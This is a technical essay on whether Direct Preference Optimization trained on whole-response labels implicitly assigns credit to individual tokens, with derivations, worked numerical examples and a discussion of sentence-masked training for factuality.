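# Does response-level DPO already assign credit to individual tokens?

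## What would it mean for DPO to give credit to single tokens?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training shifts the language model's probabilities toward the better response and away from the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to fit a language model to people's preferences.

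The judgment in each example covers a whole response and doesn't show which sentence or word made the worse response worse. Working out which parts of a response raised or lowered its overall score is called credit assignment, and researchers disagree about whether DPO does it. Some argue that a model trained with DPO already contains a score for every token (the small unit of text that language models read and write) and that these scores can identify the faulty words. Others find that models become more factual when the training loss also takes account of which sentences are true. These positions partly concern different things, and distinguishing them requires a little mathematics.

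### Preference pairs, the reference model and the loss

A token is usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampling rule picks one token, and the process repeats until the response ends.

DPO normally starts from a model already fine-tuned on good example answers. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, and measure later changes in probability against it. For each prompt $x$, they collect a chosen response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser"), which together form a preference pair.

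RLHF uses such pairs in two stages. Developers first train an explicit reward model, a separate model that gives a response a score $r(x, y)$. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting away from the reference model. This takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must be in memory at once, and the language model has to generate new responses at every step.

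DPO aims at the same objective by algebra. The best possible model under the penalised objective has a known formula: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

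Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the trained model's probability for the whole response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very costly to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for one pair:

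$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO uses an implicit reward instead of an explicit reward model. A response's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

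### How the implicit reward splits into tokens

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. So the implicit reward is also a sum, with one term for each token $y_t$ given the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

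Each term is a token log-ratio, which is positive if training made the token more likely at that position, negative if it made the token less likely, and zero if the probability did not change.

Suppose the prompt is "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" and the rejected response is "It landed in 1968." The right year is 1969. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and that the tokenizer keeps the year whole, so the response has five tokens. The table gives invented probabilities for the reference model and for two models that DPO training might produce.

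| Token | Reference model | Model A | Token log-ratio, A | Model B | Token log-ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.010 | 0.131 | −0.134 |
| landed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.005 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1968 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.139 | 0.20 | 0 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Whole response | 0.0288 | 0.0075 | −0.134 | 0.0075 | −0.134 |

In Model A, nearly all of the negative score falls on the wrong year, so colouring the tokens by their log-ratios would make the error easy to see. In Model B, all of the negative score falls on the harmless word "It". After "It landed in", Model B is exactly as likely as the reference model to continue with 1968.

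The implicit reward of the response is still −0.134 under both models. Suppose the chosen response is "Apollo 11 landed in 1969." and its implicit reward is +0.050 under either model. The difference is 0.184, and the loss is about 0.605 for both, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero. The loss on this pair therefore does not distinguish Model A from Model B. The short program that Rafailov and colleagues printed with their paper shows this too, because its loss function takes in one log-probability per response, already summed over tokens. If DPO training tends to produce models like A, the cause must lie in the rest of the data or in the way a neural network learns.

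The per-token terms enter the sum with equal weight, but they can differ in size. In Model A, one token out of five supplies practically the entire score. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes DPO as implicitly treating all tokens as equal contributors to the preference signal, and points out that a factual error in one token can be enough to flip a preference label. This description is correct about the weights, but it is overstated if taken to mean that every token contributes the same amount to the score.

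### Why factual errors make the problem sharp

A single label is hardly a handicap for a five-token answer, because few tokens could be at fault. It is more of a handicap for long factual answers, which can mix supported and unsupported claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators break each one into "atomic facts", short claims that each carry one piece of information. Other annotators then checked the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT at the time wrote an average of 7.9 sentences and 34.7 claims per biography, and its factual precision (the share of claims that the source supported) was 58.3%. An average answer therefore contained roughly twenty supported claims and fourteen that Wikipedia did not support or that the annotators judged irrelevant.

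When two such biographies form a preference pair, the one with more supported claims becomes the chosen response. It may still contain a dozen false statements, and the rejected one may contain nearly as many true statements as the chosen one. A response-level label records only which of the two was better. Sentence-level labeling gives one label per sentence, or about eight for a biography of this kind, and claim-level labeling gives about thirty-five.

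Even sentence-level labels can be too coarse. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict on such a sentence must be partly wrong. Some earlier evaluations labeled these sentences "partial support". *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of Min and colleagues' measure, evaluates claims instead, partly because that label is subjective.

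Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but the labelling problem remains. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports, in the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, with 7.2 correct claims per response. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 7.7. If the percentages pool all claims, gpt-5-thinking made about one false claim for every 21 true ones, or about one every three responses. When a rejected response contains one error among seven or eight claims, almost all of it is correct, but the response-level label counts against all of it.

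In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this mixture. Before training, their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered 177 test questions with 461 correct and 476 incorrect sentences, according to an automatic annotator. With errors that common, few responses are wholly true or wholly false. Gu and colleagues split the log-ratio by sentence, just as the formula above splits it by token. They argue that raising the probability of a chosen response also raises the probability of any false sentence in it, while lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers that of its true sentences. They therefore use a sentence mask, which removes the false sentences of the chosen response and the true sentences of the rejected response from the sum before the loss is computed.

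The argument is plausible, but its conclusion does not follow from the sum alone, because a total can rise while some of its terms fall. The reverse happened with Model A, where the total log-ratio fell but "It" became more likely. Whether false sentences in chosen responses gain probability depends on how training spreads the change across those responses.

To build their pairs, Gu and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, had the annotator judge every sentence, and paired the responses with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences. They therefore already had sentence-level labels, which ordinary DPO on the same pairs would discard. A developer whose pairs come from people clicking on the answer they prefer has no such labels, and would have to weigh the benefit of a mask against the work of checking each sentence.

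### Three claims under one name

When people say that DPO "already does" token-level credit assignment, they may mean any of three things:

- (a) A DPO-trained model, together with its reference model, yields a score for every token.
- (b) That score marks the tokens that contain the errors.
- (c) Training on response-level labels therefore produces as factual a model as training on sentence-level or claim-level labels would.

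Claim (a) is trivially true because it follows from the rules of logarithms. It holds for any two language models that share a vocabulary and give the text non-zero probability. If we fine-tune a model on recipes and compare it with the original, every token in a biography of Napoleon will have a log-ratio, but nobody would use those log-ratios to judge whether the biography's dates are correct.

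Claim (b) is an empirical matter, and Model B shows how it could fail. Zhao and colleagues give reason for caution, citing earlier work in which the token scores gave disproportionate importance to punctuation and line breaks. To test (b), one compares the scores with labels from people or an automatic verifier that mark where the errors are. This tests localization, the ability to mark errors, which is narrower than credit assignment. Suppose a biography begins "She was born on", and the model has no information about the date. The error appears in the next few tokens, but the opening is partly responsible because it committed the model to giving a date. A score that penalised "on" might therefore be good credit assignment but would still count as a miss in a localization test.

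Claim (c) is about what a model writes after training, and it requires a different kind of evidence, a comparison of two training runs that differ only in their labels.

(b) and (c) are not always true or false together, although the word "therefore" in (c) suggests they are. Suppose the reference model gives the false year a probability of 0.90 and DPO lowers it to 0.60. The token log-ratio is −0.041, which could easily be the lowest in the response, in which case the score marks the error correctly. But the model will still write the false year more often than not. If training with sentence labels would have lowered the probability to 0.20, then (b) is true and (c) is false.

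Conversely, a model's answers can be accurate even though its token scores don't show where the error was. Models A and B both give "It landed in 1968." a probability of 0.0075, but Model B does so by making the opening unlikely. If it now tends to begin with "Apollo 11 landed in" and then give the right year, its answers could be as accurate as those of a model trained on sentence labels. It might also leave the date out, which would not lower its factual precision because, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, the measure does not penalise a model for making fewer claims.

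The best-known case for implicit credit is *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024). It rewrites the DPO loss as a sum over tokens, interprets the language model as a Q-function (an estimate of total future reward), and concludes that DPO can perform "some type of credit assignment" from feedback on whole answers. It describes its evidence as qualitative and preliminary. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu and colleagues argue that response-level training on mixed answers inevitably sends the wrong signal to some sentences, and that explicit masks fix this. The first paper mainly argues for (b) and the second against (c), so both could be right.

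Ji and Wan (2026) oppose (b) more directly in *TLRS-DPO*. They argue that a response-level objective cannot precisely locate the local patterns that spoil an otherwise acceptable response. But they compute their remedy's "risk scores" from the same log-ratios between the trained model and the reference model. They look for tokens in the rejected response whose log-ratio is unusually high, because they think the trained model has become too confident there. If the log-ratio is read as a reward, an error should have a low log-ratio instead. In Model A, the token 1968 would get the lowest reward of the five tokens but no risk score.

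## Does the theory make the per-token reward a value function?

To decide whether a high token log-ratio should be read as a reward or as overconfidence, we need to know what the log-ratio measures after perfect training. *From r to Q\**, by Rafailov and colleagues, shows that it is then an advantage, which measures how much choosing that token raised or lowered the expected reward of the response. A value is the expected reward from a partial response onward. Neither quantity directly measures whether a statement is true.

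### Writing as a series of decisions

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice. *From r to Q\** splits that choice into one step per token, using a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token deterministically gives the next state, $s_{t+1}$, and the process stops at an end-of-response token. Each step can carry a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses by the sums of their step rewards.

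In ordinary RLHF, almost all of these step rewards are zero because the explicit reward model scores only the finished response, and the whole score is assigned to the last token. The reinforcement learning algorithm still has to judge how well a partial response is going, so it estimates a value for every state. DPO has no such estimator, but Rafailov and colleagues ask whether the trained model contains the same information.

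Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state when the best possible model under the penalised objective writes the rest. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the corresponding quantity for a state together with a particular next token. They satisfy a pair of equations known as the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta\right)$$

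The upper equation adds the reward for the token, a penalty if the token is unlikely under the reference model, and the value of the text that results. The lower one combines the $Q^*$ values of all possible next tokens into a single number. The log of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum, so other good tokens contribute as well as the best one, whereas an ordinary Bellman equation would use only the best token's $Q$. Because $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended, one can calculate every $Q^*$ and $V^*$ by starting at the ends of the responses and working backwards.

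The best model then picks its tokens with probability

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

A language model produces its probabilities in much the same way. It computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. The logits multiplied by β can therefore serve as $Q^*$, which is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function*. But adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine $Q^*$ only up to a constant in each state.

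Rafailov and colleagues also prove that reward functions and optimal Q-functions $Q^*$ correspond one-to-one in this setting. The proof works backward from the ends of the responses and relies on the fact that a text that only grows can never return to an earlier state. It follows that any language model is optimal for some reward function. For example, the model fine-tuned on recipes is an optimal Q-function for a reward that favours recipes. Rafailov and colleagues concede that the reward for which a model is optimal "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

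### From the Q-function back to the reward

The next step is to run the Bellman equation in reverse. Solving the upper equation for the reward gives

$$r(s_t,a_t) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Taking logarithms in the formula for the best model gives $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_t)$. Putting this into the line above and rearranging yields the identity on which the whole interpretation depends:

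$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

On the left is the token log-ratio. On the right are the reward that the token earns at once and the value of the text after it, minus the value of the text before it. That is an advantage. (Advantage normally means $Q^* - V^*$. The $Q^*$ above includes the reference model's term, and the log-ratio is what remains after subtracting it.)

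If the reward arrives only at the end, then $r$ is zero for every earlier token, and the log-ratio of such a token is purely a change in value. A single token's log-ratio is therefore not itself a value. For example, a partial response can have a high value while its latest token has a log-ratio of zero, because the value was just as high before that token.

In the sum of the log-ratios over a response, the intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so subtracting one total from the other cancels $V^*(s_0)$, which is the same quantity as the $\beta \log Z(x)$ that cancelled in the original derivation. The result is the usual DPO loss, so the token-level derivation changes the interpretation of the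 model but not the training procedure.

### Two claims under two reward rules

A small example shows what we can and cannot learn about errors from an advantage. Suppose a response makes two claims, each a single token, and the reference model gets each one right with probability 0.5. Let β be 1. Substituting the upper Bellman equation into the lower one gives a way to compute a value. We add each possible next token's reward to the value that follows it, exponentiate the sum, average the results using the reference model's probabilities, and take the logarithm.

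Suppose first that the reward is the number of right claims. With one claim still to write, the value is $\log(0.5e^1 + 0.5e^0) = 0.62$, and with two to write it is 1.24. A right first claim gives a reward of 1 and leaves a value of 0.62, so its log-ratio is 1 + 0.62 − 1.24 = +0.38. A wrong one gives no reward, so its log-ratio is −0.62. The second claim has the same two possible log-ratios, whether the first was right or wrong.

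Now suppose that the reward is 1 if both claims are right and 0 otherwise. The value is again 0.62 after a right first claim, but 0 after a wrong one, because the reward will then be 0 whatever the second claim is. The value at the start is $\log(0.5e^{0.62} + 0.5e^0) = 0.36$. A right first claim therefore scores +0.26 and a wrong one −0.36.

| First claim | Second claim | Scores if reward counts right claims | Scores if reward needs both right |
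|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +0.38, +0.38 | +0.26, +0.38 |
| Right | Wrong | +0.38, −0.62 | +0.26, −0.62 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.62, +0.38 | −0.36, 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.62, −0.62 | −0.36, 0 |

Under the counting rule, a reader could find every error from the scores. Under the all-or-nothing rule, once the first claim is wrong, the second scores 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a reader could not detect a second error. Even the best possible model would give exactly these scores. They are correct as credit assignment, because the second claim made no difference to the reward, but they would do badly in a test of error localization.

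Real labels fall between these rules. Gu and colleagues chose winners by the share of correct sentences, which is close to counting. A reader who stops trusting a biography after its first error is judging it by something closer to the all-or-nothing rule. Two developers who label the same responses by different rules could both train DPO perfectly and still get token scores that reveal different numbers of errors.

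Even in the ideal case, the size of a token's score depends on the penalty setting β and on how often the reference model makes the error, as well as on the error itself. If β is 1, a single right claim earns a reward of 1, and the reference model gets this claim wrong 99% of the time, the value before the claim is only 0.02. A wrong claim therefore scores −0.02 and a right one +0.98. At this setting, a popular misconception that the reference model repeats nearly every time gets almost no penalty, because it barely changes the expected reward. At β = 0.1, the DPO default, the same error would score −0.54, which is much easier to see.

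### The running total

A value does appear if one adds up the log-ratios so far. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, wanted a cheap process reward model, meaning a model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They prove that the running total of log-ratios after $t$ tokens satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, y_{\le t})}\left[ e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta} \right]$$

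where $r_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward of a finished response. To read the right-hand side, stop the response after token $t$ and let the reference model finish it in every possible way. Exponentiate the implicit reward of each finished response (divided by β), average the results according to how likely each ending is, and take the logarithm. The proof needs only the fact that probabilities add up to one. Averaged over the reference model's continuations, the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the continuation is exactly 1, so only the ratio for the text already written survives.

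If the reward comes only at the end and training has reached the exact optimum, the running total of the tokens' log-ratios equals the value of the current text minus the value of the prompt. Each token's log-ratio is therefore the change in value from adding that token. Yuan and colleagues define their process reward as this change.

The log-average always lies between the plain average and the maximum. In the all-or-nothing example, after a right first claim, the average reward over the possible endings is 0.5, the maximum is 1, and the log-average at β = 1 is 0.62. Yuan and colleagues see this as an advantage over the usual way to label a step without human help, which is to sample several continuations and count how many reach the right answer. They argue that counting a step as good if any continuation succeeds overrates it, while using the share that succeed underrates it when the sampler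 is too weak for a hard problem. A value in between might avoid both errors, but the proof doesn't show that the log-average is closer to the truth than either bound, and the log-average changes with β. At β = 0.1, the value after a right first claim is 0.93, close to the maximum. A right first claim then scores only +0.07 and a wrong one −0.86, compared with +0.26 and −0.36 at β = 1.

A more serious limit is that $r_\theta$ is the model's own implicit reward. Yuan and colleagues stress that the proposition doesn't depend on the training loss, and it doesn't depend on training at all. For the recipe model, the running total is a log-average of how recipe-like the finished text will be. The running totals reflect whatever the whole-response scores measure, so they track correctness if those scores do so across the reference model's continuations. Experiments are needed to check this, such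 as Yuan and colleagues' tests on choosing the best of several maths solutions.

### Many token rewards, one best model

Different token rewards can lead to the same preferences. Under the counting rule, one could give a point for each right claim as the model writes it, or give both points at the end. One could also add five extra points after the first claim and subtract them after the second. Each finished response gets the same total under all three schemes, so comparing finished responses can't reveal which scheme is in use.

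Potential-based shaping generalises these schemes. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The added terms cancel over a whole response, except at its two ends. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every response, then every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such a change leaves the best policy unchanged. The advantage identity has this form, with $V^*$ as $\Phi$. *From r to Q\** concludes in Theorem 1 that for any token reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some language model has log-ratios equivalent to it under shaping. Restricting DPO to rewards that are log-ratios therefore doesn't limit which preferences between whole responses, or which best policies, it can represent.

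*RED* (2024), which proposes a way of spreading a whole-response reward over tokens, goes further and concludes that DPO "can implicitly perform any type of reward redistribution". DPO can represent the effect of any redistribution because its loss is the same for all redistributions with the same totals. This makes the conclusion a weaker recommendation than it sounds, since something other than the loss would have to lead DPO to a useful redistribution.

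Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what comparisons can reveal about the reward in general decision processes with discounted future rewards. Even unlimited comparisons between whole trajectories (complete runs, such as whole responses), with Bradley–Terry noise, determine the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in steps that can never occur. If people could also compare fragments of any length, down to single steps, the shaping ambiguity would vanish and the data would determine the reward of every possible step. This is a theoretical argument for finer labels, though a sentence-level verdict on truth is not quite the same as a comparison of fragments.

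Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity about the reward matters only if it changes the outcome one cares about. The ambiguity from shaping is harmless if the goal is the best-behaved model, since all the compatible rewards lead to the same model. It does matter to someone who wants to know which sentence the annotator objected to, because no number of whole-response comparisons can distinguish an annotator who takes off a point at the false sentence from one who takes it off at the end. The advantages are the same for both annotators, though, and DPO recovers them under ideal conditions.

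### What ideal conditions require

The strongest theoretical argument for implicit credit is that, with enough comparisons, whole-response labels determine a score for each token. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO on a finite list of responses has exactly one optimum if the sampling process and the reference model both give every response a positive probability. The optimal model's probabilities for all possible responses determine its probability for each token, and therefore each token log-ratio. But this requires coverage of every response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ five-token responses.

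Incomplete coverage also weakens any guarantee about what the model will write. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that global coverage is necessary and sufficient for a performance guarantee for DPO. With global coverage, the gap in reward between the best model and the DPO model is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the error of the implicit reward on pairs drawn from the reference model and $C$ measures how badly those draws can under-represent the responses that another model would write. An implicit reward that is accurate on typical responses can still mislead if training pushes the model toward text that the reference model rarely produces. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that if the pairs contain no responses with high true reward, the loss provides no direct signal to make such responses more likely.

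The exact optimum also assumes that training can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt–response pairs, so a change that helps with one response alters others. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can represent, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has one adjustable parameter. Increasing the parameter makes the response with reward 2 more likely and the one with reward 3 less likely. If most training pairs compare the responses with rewards 2 and 1, DPO increases the parameter, and the best response ends up less likely than before training. This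 happens even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. One-parameter models exaggerate the problem, and the analysis applies to large β, where the model stays near its starting point. Still, the example shows that token scores from a real network can depend on which comparisons the developer collected most often.

Finally, the labels have to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better response wins more often but not always. Labels for factual accuracy tend to break this condition. If an automatic checker always prefers the biography with the larger share of correct sentences, the winner is certain. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) explains that a preference that is certain implies an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal model gives the rejected response a probability of zero for any finite β. A single token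 with probability zero is enough to do this, and it need not be the token that contains the error. In practice, developers stop training long before that point, so they read scores from a model that hasn't reached the optimum, and even the optimal model's scores wouldn't show where the error was.

### What a finite set of pairs leaves open

With real data, many ways of dividing the credit give the same loss. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which derives a close relative of DPO for sequential tasks and tests it on simulated robots, gives a precise reason. The preference data can be written as a table with a column for each token in each context and a row for each preference pair. An entry is +1 if the token belongs to the chosen response, −1 if it belongs to the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The loss depends only on each row's sum of log-probabilities, weighted by these entries,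 so changes that cancel out within every row don't affect it. A pair of 200-token biographies gives only one row, with up to 400 non-zero entries. Models A and B from the Apollo example differ by such a change.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* also proves that its method learns a consistent advantage function, meaning one that is optimal for some reward, however little data it has. The same holds for DPO. Model B's scores are also proper advantages, for a strange reward that penalizes the word "It", so a proof that the log-ratios are advantages doesn't rule Model B out.

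The freedom extends to whole responses. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* analyses the case where preference pairs share no responses and each response has its own parameter. It finds that the optima of the DPO loss then include models that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data, and almost none on the chosen ones. Increasing β slows the approach to these optima but doesn't change them. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces this freedom to a simplification of DPO's regulariser, the part of the objective that limits drift from the reference model. With the complete regulariser, the probabilities of all responses absent from the data change by the same factor. Computing the complete regulariser exactly would require going through every possible response, so the paper uses an approximation.

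Removing that freedom would not ensure that the token scores identify the mistake, as the Apollo example shows. Suppose training lowers the probability of "It landed in 1968." from 0.0288 to 0.0075, as in Models A and B, and raises the probabilities of all other responses by one common factor. The token log-ratios are then −0.002 for "It", −0.007 for "landed", −0.003 for "in", −0.096 for "1968" and −0.026 for the full stop. The year takes about 72% of the penalty because it was the least likely token and because the rest of the response was nearly certain after it. The calculation used only the reference model's probabilities and the fact that the response lost, so "1968" would take the same share if it were the right year and the response had lost for its tone.

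A learner that shares information between responses will divide the penalty differently. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* also analyses a bag-of-words model, which has one number for each word and ignores word order. In this model, DPO moves probability toward strings that repeat whichever word is most over-represented in the chosen response. The label is the same as before, and the different division of credit comes entirely from the model's structure. A large neural network generalises in far subtler ways, and may well have learned before DPO that dates can be wrong. If its token scores identify errors, that ability comes from this generalisation and from the data, since the theorem would hold even if the scores did not identify errors.

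Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to that of the true reward, and they leave open whether DPO or a separately trained reward model does better. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), which uses DPO to estimate token rewards, attaches the same condition to its own theorem. In the Apollo example, one extra pair would help a great deal. Suppose "It landed in 1969." is preferred to "It landed in 1968." If Model B leaves every probability after "It" unchanged, it gives both responses the same implicit reward, and its loss on that pair stays at 0.693, the level before training. Model A has already made 1968 less likely, so its loss is lower unless it has reduced the probability of 1969 by at least as large a factor.

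## How can one label per response teach anything about single tokens?

The extra Apollo pair helps because its two responses differ only in the year. The responses in most pairs have much less in common. To see what DPO can learn from either kind of pair, we need to follow one training step.

### One multiplier for a whole response

Let $m$ be the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, so that the loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants and drop out. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the chain rule gives the direction in which training moves the model's parameters θ:

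$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

Each term in the sums is the change in the parameters that would make one token more likely. DPO multiplies every term for the chosen response by the same positive number, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and every term for the rejected response by its negative. If β is 0.1, this number is 0.05 at the start of training, when $m$ is zero, and about 0.005 when $m$ reaches 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without the factor $\sigma(-m)$, but this factor depends only on how well the model ranks the pair as a whole.

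Tokens with equal multipliers can still get updates of different sizes. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that the size of a token's gradient at the model's output scores is $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. In the Apollo answer, that is 1.6 for "1968" and 0.2 for the full stop, whether or not the year is correct.

Any difference that correlates with truth must have another source. Text that both responses share can cancel out, the same claim can appear in many pairs, and changing the network's parameters affects many texts at once.

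### Adding up right and wrong pushes

Suppose the chosen response has eight true sentences and two false ones, the rejected response has six true and four false, and every sentence gets a push of the same size.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 8 up | 6 down | +2 |
| False sentences | 2 up | 4 down | −2 |

DPO pushes eight of the 20 sentences the wrong way. It pushes up the two false ones in the chosen response and pushes down the six true ones in the rejected response. A sentence mask would remove exactly these eight pushes. Even without a mask, the net push is up for true sentences and down for false ones, but this helps only if pushes on different sentences can add up.

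They add up most simply when the same claim recurs. Four of the six false sentences above are in the rejected response. If the rest of the data look similar, each appearance of a false claim has a two in three chance of being in a rejected response, where DPO pushes it down. The chance that most appearances push the claim down is 86% after nine independent appearances and 96% after 25. The signal for true claims is weaker, because only eight of the 14 true sentences are in the chosen response. After nine appearances, the chance that most push a true claim up is 67%.

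The model learns more from pairs with a wider gap in accuracy. If the chosen response had nine true sentences and one false, and the rejected response had three true and seven false, training would push only four of the 20 sentences the wrong way. Gu and colleagues widened the gap by pairing the most and least accurate of several responses.

Response-level labels should therefore work well against repeated habits, such as giving an exact birth date for every obscure person or crediting every scientist with a prize. They should work poorly on one-off facts, because a wrong birth year for a minor poet may appear in only one pair, where it has a one in three chance of being in the chosen response. Training on the same data again doesn't help, since the pair pushes the year's probability in the same direction each time.

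The exception is a model that generalises from one falsehood to another. Its internal state when it invents a date may differ from its state when it recalls one. If so, thousands of pairs about other people could teach it to avoid claims it makes in the inventing state. The poet's birth year would then become less likely, even though its own pair had made it more likely.

### Does DPO "maximize" false sentences?

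Gu and colleagues argue for sentence masks on the grounds that the probability of a false sentence in a chosen response "would be maximized" along with the rest. The loss doesn't require this, since it constrains only the total margin. The update does contain a term that raises the false sentence's probability, but it also contains terms for 19 other sentences, which affect that probability too.

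How much they move it depends on how similar the sentences' gradients are. Suppose a sentence's own term changes its log-probability by 1, in units of the common multiplier. Suppose also that the term for another sentence changes it by $s$ if the two are both true or both false, and by $u$ if one is true and the other false, with a minus sign for terms from the rejected response. For a false sentence in the chosen response of the 8/2 and 6/4 pair, the total is

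$$1 + s - 4s + 8u - 6u = 1 - 3s + 2u$$

If $u$ is zero, the false sentence loses probability whenever $s$ is above one third. With a batch of $N$ such pairs, the total becomes $1 - s - 2N(s-u)$, so the false sentence loses probability when $s - u$ exceeds $(1-s)/(2N)$. For 100 pairs and an $s$ of 0.10, the gap only has to exceed 0.0045. A true sentence in a rejected response gains probability under the same condition.

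So the wrong pushes can be outweighed if the network processes false sentences slightly more like each other than like true ones. If $s$ and $u$ are equal, the masking argument holds in full and every false sentence in a chosen response gains probability. The calculation covers only one step, with equal-sized gradients, but it shows which quantities to measure in a real model.

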